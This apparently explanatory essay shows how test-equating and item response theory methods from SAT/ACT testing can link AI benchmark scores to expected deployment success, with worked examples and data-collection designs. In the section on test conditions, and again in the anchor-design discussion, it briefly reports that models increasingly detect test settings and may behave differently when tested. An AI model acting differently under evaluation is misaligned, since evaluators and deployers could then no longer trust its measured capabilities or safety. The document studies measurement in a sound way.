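# Translating AI capability evaluation scores into expected real-world performance with test equating methods

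## How educational tests are put on one scale

Test equating is a set of statistical methods for making scores on different versions of a test comparable. Testing organisations developed these methods over the past century for human examinations, and AI researchers have recently begun to borrow them to help predict real-world performance from test scores. For example, a company or government may have to estimate how often a language model that answers 70% of a test's questions correctly will succeed, fail or cause harm in real use.

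A benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that evaluators use to compare many AI systems. Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a system could help someone do serious damage, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Deployment is the release of a system to its users, who bring their own tasks and conditions.

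According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on AI measurement, every evaluation of this sort produces the same kind of table. Each column is an item, which is a question, task or attack scored separately. Each row is a test taker, which is often more than a model alone. The table for SWE-bench Verified, where systems repair reported faults in real software projects, has 500 items and 134 test takers. Each test taker is a model combined with a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies tools and recovers from errors. A good scaffold raises the score, so the score measures the combination rather than the model alone.

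Red-team attacks can also go in the table, with "safe" or "unsafe" in the cells. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) apply the methods of educational testing to AI in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, but they leave out red-teaming because, they argue, the right response to an attack depends on context and values in a way that the answer to a mathematics question does not.

### What a percentage mixes together

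*Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) illustrates the basic difficulty with a 40-item test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next. The two years used different questions, so the second group of students may have known more, the second set of questions may have been easier, or both. We can't tell which from the averages alone, because each average depends on both who took the test and what was on it.

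The 70% has the same defect, because the same model would score lower on a harder set of questions. Truong and colleagues say that evaluation today shows how a model did on a past benchmark, but not how it would do on new items of the same kind. Deployment changes the items even more, since users do not choose their requests to resemble a test.

### The logistic model

Item response theory (IRT) separates the two ingredients. It is a family of statistical models that give the chance of success on an item from the test taker's ability and the item's own properties. The version most useful here is the two-parameter logistic model:

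P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the test taker succeeds on the item. Ability, θ (theta), is the test taker's position on the scale, and difficulty, b, is the item's position on the same scale. An item's difficulty is the ability at which P is one half, because the exponent is zero when θ equals b. Discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises around that point.

If an item has difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5, and a test taker has ability 2, the difference between ability and difficulty is 1, and multiplying it by the discrimination gives 1.5. Since exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, P is 1/1.22, or 0.82. A test taker with ability 0 has a chance of only 0.18 on the same item. If the discrimination were 0.5 instead, the two chances would be 0.62 and 0.38, so the item would distinguish much less well between the two test takers.

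Some programs multiply the discrimination parameter a by an extra constant D. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, explains that D is sometimes 1 and sometimes 1.702. The second value brings the logistic curve close to the cumulative normal curve of older models. Two programs can therefore report discriminations that differ by a factor of 1.7 for the same item.

Educational testers cannot observe P directly, because nobody can answer the same question fifty times as if it were new each time. They see one right or wrong answer and infer P through the model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, points out that an AI evaluator can instead run a language model on one item many times, with random sampling switched on and no memory between runs, and count the successes. Evaluators can therefore check the formula against observed frequencies, which educational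 testers have had to do indirectly.

The one-parameter version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives every item a discrimination of 1, so the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. If one test taker's ability is one unit above another's, its odds of success are about 2.7 times as high on every item. In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, regardless of which items were answered correctly. Anyone who ranks models on a leaderboard by plain accuracy assumes this, usually without having checked it. Under the two-parameter model, a correct answer to a highly discriminating item should count for more.

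Researchers have long disagreed about which version to prefer. Defenders of the Rasch model value its clean comparisons and are willing to discard items that do not fit. Moses observes that discarding items can narrow what the test measures, while models with more parameters fit real data more closely but are harder to explain. To account for guessing, a three-parameter version adds a minimum probability of a correct answer, which might be near 0.25 for a four-option multiple-choice item.

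Under the Rasch version, the 70% success rate on the benchmark implies an ability of about 0.85 if every item has difficulty 0. If the deployment tasks have difficulty 2 on the same scale, the formula predicts that the same AI model will succeed on about 24% of them. This forecast requires knowing the difficulty of the deployment tasks on the benchmark's scale, and it assumes that a single ability governs performance on both sets of tasks.

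The second condition can fail. Truong and colleagues call the independence of ability estimates from the choice of items an aspiration, which holds when the model is right and fails when, for example, the items draw on several distinct skills. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* reports that the Rasch and two-parameter models fit benchmarks well, but warns that the relation between benchmark performance and real-world usefulness shifts over time. A good fit within a benchmark is therefore not evidence that its scale extends to ordinary use.

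### A scale with no natural zero or unit

Even where the model fits perfectly, its numbers are partly a matter of convention. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, show why with a few lines of algebra. Choose any positive number A and any number B. Replace every ability θ with Aθ + B, every difficulty b with Ab + B, and every discrimination a with a/A. The quantity inside the exponential becomes

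(a/A) × ((Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)) = (a/A) × A(θ − b) = a(θ − b)

B cancels when difficulty is subtracted from ability, and A cancels because discrimination is divided by it, so every probability stays the same. In the worked example, if A is 100 and B is 500, ability changes from 2 to 700, difficulty from 1 to 600, and discrimination from 1.5 to 0.015. The difference between ability and difficulty is now 100, and multiplying it by 0.015 gives 1.5 as before, so the probability is still 0.82. Because both sets of numbers give the same probabilities, no amount of data could show that one set is the true one.

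The ability scale is much like the Celsius scale. The difference between 10° and 20° equals the difference between 20° and 30°, but 20° is not twice as hot as 10° because the zero point is a convention. Likewise, a model with ability 2 is not twice as able as a model with ability 1.

Calibration, the estimation of abilities and item properties from a table of responses, requires a choice of zero and unit. Software commonly gives the test takers in the data an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the same item can get a different difficulty value when the calibration is repeated with a different group. For example, an item might lie one unit above the average of last year's models. If this year's models have the same spread but are on average 1.5 units better, a new calibration on them puts the item at −0.5 because the zero has moved, not because the item has become easier.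 In a hypothetical case that Cook and Eignor work through, 20 identical items have an average difficulty of 0.76 in one calibration and 0.43 in another.

An ability of 1.2 from one calibration therefore cannot be compared with an ability of 0.9 from another without converting one scale to the other. If the model holds, the two scales differ only in origin and unit, so the conversion is a straight line with slope A and intercept B. In the Rasch model, the fixed discrimination already sets the unit, so only B is unknown. Estimating the unknown values requires some overlap between the two sets of data.

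### Test forms and anchor items

A test form is one set of questions written to a test's common specification. Testing programmes keep producing new forms because questions leak. The SAT, the American college admissions test, was introducing a new form at every national test date when Cook and Eignor wrote. Benchmark questions also leak into training data, and some benchmark makers respond by adding new ones. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, keeps adding problems from recent competitions. Stanford AIMS Lab counts 72 models and 1,055 problems in its table, but the older models were tested on only the first 713 or 880. The older and newer models have in effect taken different forms, so their raw percentages are not comparable.

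Anchor items connect two forms of a test because they appear on both. Kolen illustrates the idea with two exam forms of 100 questions each, 20 of which are the same. Group A takes the first form and averages 72, while group B takes the second and averages 77. The second form may be easier or group B may be better, and the totals alone don't show which. On the 20 shared questions, group A gets 65% right and group B gets 75%. Because these questions are identical, the ten-point gap must come from the groups. Yet group B scored only five points higher on its full form, so the second form appears to be about five points harder than the first.

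Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and says a proper equating method could even reverse the conclusion. Much depends on how well the shared questions represent the whole test. Still, the same logic applies to IRT. Each anchor item has two difficulty estimates, one from each calibration, and A and B come from the line that best maps one set of estimates onto the other. An anchor between a benchmark and deployment would be a task that evaluators set under test conditions and that also occurs in real use.

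Strict equating requires, among other things, that both test forms measure the same ability with the same reliability, so an anchor alone does not make two tests equivalent. Cook and Eignor state that no equating procedure works properly on tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability.

### From the Army Alpha to the SAT

The first large testing programme with interchangeable forms was the United States Army's Army Alpha, an intelligence test given to recruits in the First World War. Its makers wanted several forms so that recruits could not cheat. Moses recounts that they assigned questions to forms at random, checked the difficulty of each form, and treated raw scores on the forms that passed as interchangeable. They built the forms to be equally difficult and did not adjust scores afterwards.

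Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had worked on the Army tests, adapted the Army Alpha test into the SAT (EBSCO, *Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) begins*). Students first sat it in June 1926. For more than a decade the College Board, which ran the test, rescaled the scores so that every sitting had an average of 500. *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002) explains why this method stopped working. When there was one sitting a year, hardly anyone compared scores across sittings. In 1938 the Board began to hold two sittings a year, and the groups who took them differed in ability, so a candidate who sat with the abler group received a lower score for the same performance.

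The remedy was an anchor, a set of common items that links one test form to another. Dorans dates the first such link to the verbal test of June 1940. Histories usually give 1941 as the start of anchor equating on the SAT because the verbal scale that lasted began with the April 1941 sitting. In the *Conclusion* of a history of the SAT, David Hubin adds that admissions officers had pressed for equating, and that test makers could no longer experiment freely once every form had to match its predecessors.

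The April 1941 scale remained in use until April 1995. The average verbal score was 501 in 1941, about 475 in the early 1960s and about 425 by 1980. The old practice of rescaling at each sitting would have hidden this decline by setting the average to 500 every time. Hubin is sceptical of how the public interpreted the decline, since people blamed schools and society and seldom asked whether the test still meant the same thing. The scale also came to work poorly for top scores. On some later verbal forms a perfect paper converted to only 760 or 770, though the Board awarded 800 anyway, and leaving out one question of 85 could lower a student's score by 30 or 40 points.

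IRT developed alongside this practice. Van der Linden's *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models* traces the two-parameter model to Frederic Lord in 1952 and the three-parameter model to Allan Birnbaum in 1968. The main change for equating was that testers could work with single items instead of whole forms. They could assemble a new form from items of known difficulty and calculate its conversion table before any student had seen the form, a procedure called pre-equating. This assumes that each item is as hard on the new form as it was before, and Moses cautions that even changing the order or context of the questions can violate that assumption.

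## Choosing between equating, alignment and prediction

When the College Board linked one SAT form to another, it knew exactly what it was linking because it had written both forms. An AI evaluator usually starts with only the benchmark defined. The benchmark has fixed items and a scoring rule, but performance in real use has neither until someone defines them. The evaluator's first job is therefore to write down the target quantity, which is the deployment outcome being forecast, with its tasks, users, conditions, success criterion and unit.

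### The target quantity

Suppose an online shop wants a language model to answer its customers. "How good the model is at customer support" is a poor target quantity because two analysts could both measure it correctly and get different results. One might count every conversation that ends without a complaint and report 95%, while the other might count only those in which the model followed the shop's policy and report 60%.

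A better target quantity is the percentage of refund requests that the model decides correctly under the shop's written policy, without help from staff. The requests are those that customers send in English through the shop's chat window in an ordinary month. The model has the shop's instructions and can look up orders. A trained reviewer judges each decision.

The choice of unit can change the error rate a great deal. If 1% of requests go wrong and the errors are independent, a day with 30 requests has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. For red-team results, the definition also needs a threat model specifying who is attacking and with what resources.

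The benchmark score needs similar care. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every reported score carry a path with five levels: the family of benchmarks, the composite index if there is one, the benchmark, the split (a subset of its items) and the metric. The paper's example is a reported score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, a family of mathematics problems. The number is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced split of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported in the Artificial Analysis index. An evaluator who links "the MATH score" to a deployment outcome without this detail may later apply the link to a different set of problems.

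### Six requirements for equating

Linking is any method of relating scores on one test to scores on another. Moses ranks the kinds of link by how much they let a user do with the scores, using a framework that goes back to *Linking and Equating* (Holland and Dorans, 2006). Equating is the strictest kind, and it lets a user substitute a score on one form for a score on the other for any purpose. Scale alignment converts scores symmetrically so that the score distributions of two tests match in a stated population. Prediction gives the expected outcome on one measure from a score on another, with its error, and works in one direction only.

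Moses lists six requirements for equating: the same construct, the same conditions, equal and high reliability, equity, population invariance and symmetry. Two cases show how demanding these requirements are. In one, the maintainers of a 500-item benchmark write 500 new items to the same specification because the old ones have leaked. In the other, an evaluator wants to link scores on that benchmark to performance on the shop's refund requests.

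A construct is the skill or trait that a test measures. The new benchmark version can measure the same construct as the old one if its writers keep to the specification. Handling refund requests probably requires a different skill, such as working out what an annoyed customer wants. A shared label is weak evidence that two tests measure the same construct. *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Linn and Kiplinger, 1994) describes a study in which specialists sorted the questions of three commercial mathematics tests into the subject areas of the National Assessment (NAEP), a survey of American pupils. A disproportionate number fell under numbers and operations, so the commercial tests covered a different mix of topics from the survey, although all of them tested eighth-grade mathematics.

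When test makers revise a test, they have to decide whether it still measures the same construct. The makers of the ACT have faced this decision twice. In 1989 they replaced two sections and, according to *Suggestions for the Evaluation and Use of Concordance Results* (Hanson, Harris and colleagues, 2001), did not treat old and new scores as interchangeable. A more recent revision changed the length of sections, gave students more time per question and removed science from the overall score. This time ACT judged that the constructs were the same and kept the old scale of 1 to 36. *The Enhanced ACT Linking Study Report* describes a June 2024 study that linked the two versions and an October 2024 study of ways to administer the test. Benchmark maintainers who publish a "version 2" face the same decision, and they could run a similar linking study before release.

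The second requirement, equal conditions, covers instructions, timing, scoring and permitted aids. Moses adds conditions that the tester doesn't control, such as the stakes and how people prepared. For a language model, the conditions include its tools, computing budget and sampling settings, and leaked questions are a form of preparation. One organisation can hold most of these conditions constant across two benchmark versions, but comparing figures from different organisations is much riskier. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 published results and found that, where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures diverged by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. They also found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

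Deployment changes nearly all of these conditions at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, a problem with no close equivalent in school testing. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a perfect copy of the deployment tasks would not reproduce the conditions of use.

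Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test takers rather than from chance. Suppose a group of models has true success rates that average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 500 items, chance adds an error of about 2 points, so the reliability is about 0.86. If the shop's reviewers check only 200 requests per model, the error is 3.2 points and the reliability is about 0.70. Checking more requests would raise it, so deployment data can meet this requirement more easily than the other requirements, provided the reviewers agree.

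Unequal reliability also violates the equity requirement, under which test takers of any given ability should have no reason to prefer one test to the other. If the pass mark is 75%, a model with a true success rate of 70% has about a 6% chance of passing by luck on the 200 requests and less than a 1% chance on the 500 items, so its developer would prefer the shorter test. Hanson and colleagues cite Frederic Lord's proof that exact equity holds only when two tests are parallel or both are free of error. Moses therefore treats the requirements as aspirations. Two well-made versions of a benchmark can come close to meeting them.

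Population invariance means that the conversion should be the same whichever group of test takers the analyst uses to estimate it. Two versions of a benchmark can meet this requirement, but they may fail it if the old version leaks into training data. The leak raises scores on the old version only for models trained after it, so those models need a different conversion from earlier ones. There is little reason to expect invariance between a benchmark and deployment, because a developer who trains heavily on benchmark-style tasks may raise a model's benchmark score much more than its success rate on refunds.

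Finally, symmetry requires that converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score. Any alignment of two benchmark versions meets this requirement, but prediction is asymmetric by design. This does not matter for the shop, because nobody needs to infer a benchmark score from a refund record.

School grades are the closest educational parallel to performance in deployment. *Correspondences Between ACT™ and SAT® I Scores* (Dorans, 1999) contrasts admission tests, which students take in a few hours under standard conditions, with grades, which accumulate over years under varied ones. Dorans concludes that the best anyone can expect is to predict one from the other. The same reasoning applies to a benchmark score and an AI system's performance on a month of refund requests.

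### Alignment and regression on the same numbers

The difference between alignment and prediction is easiest to see in the linear formulas that Moses gives. Let X be the benchmark score and Y the deployment success rate, both in percent. To align a score x, the analyst finds the value of Y that lies equally many standard deviations (SD) from its mean:

aligned Y = mean of Y + (SD of Y / SD of X) × (x − mean of X)

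Linear regression, the simplest method of prediction, multiplies the second term by the correlation r between the two measures:

predicted Y = mean of Y + r × (SD of Y / SD of X) × (x − mean of X)

Suppose X has a mean of 60 and an SD of 10 across a group of past models, Y has a mean of 40 and an SD of 8, and the correlation between them is 0.6. A new model scores 80 on X, which is two SDs above the mean. Alignment gives a Y score of 40 + 0.8 × 20 = 56, which is also two SDs above the mean of Y. Regression gives 40 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 49.6, which is 1.2 SDs above the mean of Y.

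Regression also provides a measure of its error, the residual SD, which is the typical distance between the forecast and the actual outcome. It equals the SD of Y multiplied by √(1 − r²), or 8 × 0.8 = 6.4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of models with a score of 80 will have a deployment success rate between 37% and 62%.

The aligned value of 56 is too high as a forecast. It is one residual SD above the average outcome for models that score 80 on the benchmark, and only about 16% of them would reach it. A score of 80 partly reflects luck and strengths that help on the benchmark but not in deployment, and a forecast has to discount both. For weak models, the aligned value is too low. A benchmark score of 40 aligns to 24, but the predicted success rate is 30.4. These errors cancel across the whole group, so an evaluator who compares only the average aligned score with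 the average outcome will find no difference.

The alignment formula does not use the correlation between the two measures, so it gives an answer even when they are unrelated. Moses cites the example of two sets of independent random numbers, which an analyst can align although neither helps to predict the other. In the worked example, aligned scores typically miss the actual outcome by 7.2 points, compared with 6.4 for regression and 8 for an analyst who ignores the benchmark and guesses 40 every time. If the correlation were below 0.5, the aligned scores would have larger errors than that constant guess.

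When the correlation is high, the two formulas give nearly the same results. Dorans proposed that one score should reduce the uncertainty about another by at least half before anyone uses it as a substitute, which requires a correlation of at least 0.866 for regression. Moses calculated that linear alignment requires 0.875. The correlation between ACT and SAT totals was 0.92, which reduces the uncertainty by about 60%, whereas a correlation of 0.6 reduces it by only 20%. Dorans admits that any cut-off is arbitrary and warns that correlations shrink when test takers have similar scores. This matters for AI because the choice is often between a few leading models. A correlation of 0.9 across five years of models may be much lower among this year's best.

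An international comparison from the early 1990s shows how much the methods' results can differ in practice. Two teams used American pupils' results to express an international mathematics test on the NAEP scale. Beaton and Gonzalez aligned the two scales, while Pashley and Phillips used regression on a special sample of pupils who had taken both tests. Linn and Kiplinger report that the teams got similar results for Spain, whose average was the same as the American one. Alignment put 10.7% of Spanish pupils at the "proficient" level or above, and regression put between 10.4% and 13.0% at that level.

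For Taiwan, which scored far higher, alignment gave 54.1% and regression gave between 34.6% and 39.3%. At the "advanced" level, alignment gave 24.4% and regression gave between 5.3% and 7.5%. The teams also used different data, so the formulas may not explain the whole gap. But as expected, the methods agreed near the average and disagreed more the further scores rose above it. Regression may not have been closer to the truth, because it pulls forecasts towards the average of the group that supplied the data. Here that group was American pupils, and Taiwanese pupils came from a different population. A regression fitted to older AI models could likewise underestimate a new model that is much better than they are.

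### How a concordance depends on its group

Educational testers call an alignment between two different tests a concordance. The best known connects the ACT and the SAT, so that colleges can compare applicants who took different tests. ACT (2018) calls the content of the two tests "similar but not identical" and describes how the two testing organisations produced the present tables from the scores of nearly 600,000 students who had taken both. The tables pair scores that have the same percentile rank. In the Louisiana Board of Regents' *ACT SAT Concordance 2018* (2018), for example, an ACT score of 30 corresponds to an SAT score between 1360 and 1380. These scores rank about equally high among the students who took both tests, but a student who got 30 on the ACT wouldn't necessarily get 1370 on the SAT.

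A concordance depends on which test takers are ranked to build it. Moses reports that a concordance between the ACT total and the SAT's combined verbal and mathematics score differed between women and men and across ethnic groups, mainly because mathematics made up 25% of the ACT total and 50% of the SAT total. A group that is better at mathematics than at reading will therefore score higher on the SAT than the table for all test takers suggests.

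The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose 25% of a benchmark's tasks are programming, compared with 50% in deployment. One model succeeds on 90% of programming tasks and 50% of the rest, while another succeeds on 30% of programming tasks and 70% of the rest. Both score 60% on the benchmark, but in deployment the first will succeed on 70% of tasks and the second on 50%, so no single conversion is right for both. A link estimated mostly on programming specialists would be too optimistic for general models.

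Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced two measures of how much a link varies between groups. For one of them, as Moses presents it, the analyst takes a given score on X and finds the difference between each group's converted score and the overall one. The analyst then squares these differences, averages them with weights for group size, takes the square root and divides by the SD of Y. Suppose a benchmark score of 80 converts to 58 for one half of the models, 54 for the other half and 56 overall, and the SD of Y is 8. The result is 2/8, or a quarter of an SD. Moses notes Kolen and Brennan's objection that such an average can hide how far the groups differ from each other, which in this example is half an SD.

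Conversions from American state tests to the NAEP scale have differed by state and by sex. In a study that Linn and Kiplinger describe, Kadriye Ercikan aligned commercial tests with NAEP separately in four states. The same high score on the commercial scale converted to 305 on NAEP in one state and 325 in another. That difference is almost two thirds of a standard deviation, while sampling error would account for only a couple of points. Linn and Kiplinger's own analysis found that conversions based on boys' and girls' data differed within a state. In one state, a score near the bottom of the range converted to 213 with the boys' data and 202 with the girls', though near the top the two conversions were only 3 points apart.

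Linn and Kiplinger also tested whether a link holds over time. They estimated conversions from the 1990 results, applied them to the 1992 state test results, and compared the estimates with that year's actual NAEP results. The estimates were generally close near the median but not at the extremes. They concluded that such links could serve for a state's average but not for comparisons of its best or weakest pupils. This is discouraging for AI evaluators, who often want to know about the most capable model or the rarest failures, and whose population of test takers changes far more in two years than a state's eighth-graders do.

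How participants enter a linking study also affects its result. In 2023 the makers of the Classic Learning Test, a newer admission test popular with home-schooled and private-school students, published their own concordance with the SAT. College Board's *Higher Education Brief* (2024) objects that it relied on 4,375 students from an unrepresentative pool, most of whom reported their own SAT scores, and that it did not control for the time between the two tests. College Board sells the SAT and has an interest in the dispute, but any link should be checked for these problems. The brief also states that the 2018 ACT–SAT concordance held across subgroups, which would make that table more stable than the earlier one Moses discusses. The AI models with both benchmark scores and deployment records are the ones that companies chose to release, so a link estimated on them may not hold for a model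 that a company is considering withholding.

### A rule for choosing

The choice of link follows from the decision that the score will inform.

1. If both tests follow the same specification and one organisation can run them under the same conditions, equate them. Then repeat the estimate in separate groups of models, for instance older and newer ones. If the conversions differ by more than the decision can tolerate, treat the result as an alignment.
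2. If the tests differ but cover similar ground, and the question is about rank or about the scores of a whole group, align them and name the group. An example is carrying a trend in average scores over from a retired benchmark to its replacement.
3. If the question is what a particular system will do in deployment, predict, and report the error with the forecast. This requires test takers with results on both measures, so an evaluator who has none must collect some before fitting a link.

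A company may want to use alignment to carry a pass mark over from one test to another. The new mark will pass the same share of test takers, but not necessarily the same ones. Hanson and colleagues checked this with students who had taken both the ACT and ASSET, a college placement test. At one pair of matching cut-offs in mathematics, the two tests gave only 78% of the students the same result. With normal distributions and the correlation of 0.6 from the worked example, cut-offs at the two averages would give about 70% of models the same result, compared with 50% by chance.

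Regression doesn't solve the problem of a weak link between tests either. Hanson and colleagues studied students who had taken the ACT twice, and replaced each student's second reading score with their second science score, converted to the reading scale. Scores in the two subjects had a correlation of 0.75. Among students whose reading score had not changed, the substitute scores showed changes from about −10 to +10 on a 36-point scale. The gains were unusable for individuals whether the conversion came from alignment or from regression. An evaluator makes the same substitution by testing last year's model on one benchmark and this year's on another, then reporting the difference as progress.

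They suggest using a decision zone. A college that uses an ASSET writing score of 42 as its placement cutoff could send students with an ACT English score of 15 or less to the remedial course and those with 19 or more to the standard course. Only students with ACT scores from 16 to 18 would have to take the ASSET test.

The equivalent for an AI system is to act on the benchmark score when the forecast is clear and run a pilot in deployment when it isn't. Suppose the shop needs a success rate of at least 45% and wants to be 90% sure before it accepts or rejects a model. Using the figures from the worked example and assuming normally distributed errors, it could accept models that score above about 88 on the benchmark and reject those below about 53. Roughly three quarters of models would score between those cutoffs and need a pilot. If the correlation were 0.92, as between the ACT and the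 SAT, the cutoffs would be about 61 and 72, and about a third of models would need a pilot.

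## Collecting data that connect a benchmark to deployment

Predicting deployment performance from a benchmark requires systems with results on both, and such paired results are scarce unless somebody plans to collect them. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public data on 62 AI systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of the computing power used in training, and 26 had a time horizon (the length of task that a system completes half the time) measured by the evaluation organisation METR. Only seven had both.

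A data-collection design sets out which test takers take which tests, so that the evaluator can separate differences in difficulty from differences in ability.

### The test taker is a configuration

Costa points out that a score depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompts and agent software, the computing budget, the judge (the person or program that scores the answers) and the date. The benchmark version and the judge are part of the test. The rest describes the test taker, which is a configuration consisting of an exact model version and its instructions, tools, sampling settings and computing budget. If the online shop gives its refund model a new tool, the result is a new test taker, and the old score may no longer apply.

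The computing budget needs particular care because, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), performance depends on how much computation a model gets while it works and on how the evaluator allocates it. If scores stop rising as the budget grows, the model may have reached its limit, or a timeout or a cap on the number of turns may have cut it off. Suppose the laboratory allows 50 look-ups in the order system and the live service allows five. A request that needs eight look-ups can succeed in the laboratory but will fail in use, and an evaluator who has not recorded the caps may wrongly conclude that real customers are harder to serve.

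The instructions given to a model during testing also affect how closely its score matches its performance in use. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. It tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on their own, and also tested people who could consult one of the two models in a chat. The models' accuracy differed from that of the people using them by an average of 21 percentage points when the models had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 points when they could answer freely. About half of the apparent gap between test and use therefore came from the single-letter format, which ordinary users do not require.

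A provider can also replace the model behind an unchanged name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, propose checking for this by comparing a service's answers to a fixed set of items with answers collected earlier. They allow for some disagreement because a service does not reproduce its own answers exactly. An evaluator who collects data over several months could run this check at the start and end.

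### Six designs

In a **single-group design**, the same test takers take both tests. Moses notes that this design works with relatively small samples and gives the correlation between the tests, which regression requires. It assumes that fatigue or practice from the first test does not affect results on the second. This assumption is easy to meet with a language model that starts afresh on every item. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), thousands of models answered every item in each of five benchmarks. The items could therefore be calibrated in as many as 50 batches linked by the same models, which is rarely possible with human test takers.

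In a single-group study, the shop would run perhaps 30 configurations on both the benchmark and live refund requests. The live runs are the difficult part, because the shop won't let weak or untried models handle customers' requests just to improve its statistics. For dangerous capabilities, the equivalent of the live runs would be letting real attackers use the model.

**Randomly equivalent groups.** The tester divides one pool of test takers at random and gives each half a different test. This avoids order effects but assumes the groups are large enough to keep chance differences in ability small. The ACT uses this design, as has the SAT since its 2016 redesign. The average abilities of the two groups typically differ by about 0.03 standard deviations with 3,000 students per form, but by 0.26 with 30 models per test. The design also can't support a regression, since no test taker has both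 scores.

With AI systems, it makes more sense to randomise requests or users than models. The shop could send each incoming request to one of two models at random, so that both receive equally difficult work. Chang and colleagues assigned users to models at random for the same reason.

In a **counterbalanced-groups** design, two random groups take both tests in opposite orders, which lets the tester estimate the effect of order. A model without memory doesn't need this design, but it becomes useful when the system keeps notes between tasks, when its developer adjusts the instructions after seeing the first results, or when people take part. In the ChatBench study, users of GPT-4o outscored users of Llama by 5 points when they attempted each question alone before consulting the chatbot, and by 9 points when they consulted it from the start. This shows that order can matter when users are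 involved, although the study was not fully counterbalanced because no one answered a question with the chatbot and then again without it.

In the **nonequivalent groups with an anchor test** design, two groups take different tests but share a set of anchor items, as in Kolen's example of the two exam forms. The shop might have benchmark scores for this year's candidate models and live records for the older models it has used. It could give both groups the same 60 refund tasks in the laboratory as the anchor.

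The design assumes that the relation between the anchor and each test is the same in both groups. The shop can't check this directly, because it has no live records for the new models and no benchmark scores for the old ones. The assumption fails if the new models behave unusually well on tasks that look like tests. Moses warns of a similar problem with people. When the anchor is a separate section that doesn't count towards the score, testers have to disguise it so that candidates try equally hard on it.

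**Common items to a calibrated pool.** The tester keeps a pool of items whose difficulties are already on one scale. Each new test combines some of these items, called anchors, with new ones. The tester uses the anchors to put the new items on the same scale, then adds the new items to the pool. Anchors can come from any earlier test, but the method depends on the IRT model fitting the data and the anchors keeping the same difficulty. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) describes a pool of this kind, calibrated with the Rasch model. The evaluator needs fewer questions because they are selected to suit each AI model.

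A pool can run out of useful items as models improve. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a set of anchor items calibrated on a panel of models. If a new model is much stronger or weaker than the panel, few anchors are near its level, so its ability is hard to estimate. The proposed method then generates new items near that level and places them on the existing scale.

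In **pre-equating**, the tester estimates the link before the new form is given. In section pre-equating, random groups take a complete old form plus one section of the new form. In item pre-equating, the tester adds new, unscored items to a current test and later assembles a form from those that perform well. Moses reports that experts usually advise against pre-equating because items may perform differently in a new setting, but that testers may consider it when they need a link before the test takes place.

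AI developers are usually in that position because they want the forecast before release. The shop could let a candidate model draft decisions on live requests while its staff continue to make the real ones. These drafts would show how hard real requests are for the model without exposing customers to its mistakes, but not how customers would respond to its questions and explanations.

Moses describes the ideal design for human tests as large random groups that take a separate anchor test after the main tests. An AI evaluator can rarely assemble large random groups, but can run every available configuration on every test that can be done in a laboratory. Live data are scarce, so it makes sense to spread live trials across configurations that differ widely in ability.

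### Few test takers, many of them related

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI data differ from the data for which testers developed IRT in having fewer test takers, far more items, and test-taker abilities that are often skewed or clustered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had data on 192 models and 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks, whereas human data sets typically have thousands of people.

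The researchers tested how stable the estimates were by splitting the AI models into two halves and fitting the two-parameter model to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept on average only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. The estimates dropped because an item can divide a small set of models perfectly by luck. The best-fitting curve is then a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates towards typical values, raised the figures to 68% and 76%.

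Similarity between related models reduces the amount of information further, because versions of the same base model tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If 60 models come from six families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.8, their average is about as precise as an average of seven unrelated models. Running one model with several computing budgets widens the range of abilities in the data, but it doesn't add a family. Repeated runs don't add one either. They reduce the chance error in one system's results but don't show how other systems behave.

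The number of systems needed for a link depends on the accuracy required. Costa examined the seven-system link between two versions of METR's time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the line relating the versions was 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A slope of 1 would have meant that the new version multiplied every system's time horizon by the same factor. With so few systems, the study had a good chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems, or 23 for a similar link between MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro.

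Costa adds that the number can change a lot if evaluators choose systems across the whole range of scores. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) follows this approach with 12 language models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. A check that left out one model at a time suggested that 12 were enough for stable difficulty estimates, but it did not cover benchmarks for AI agents.

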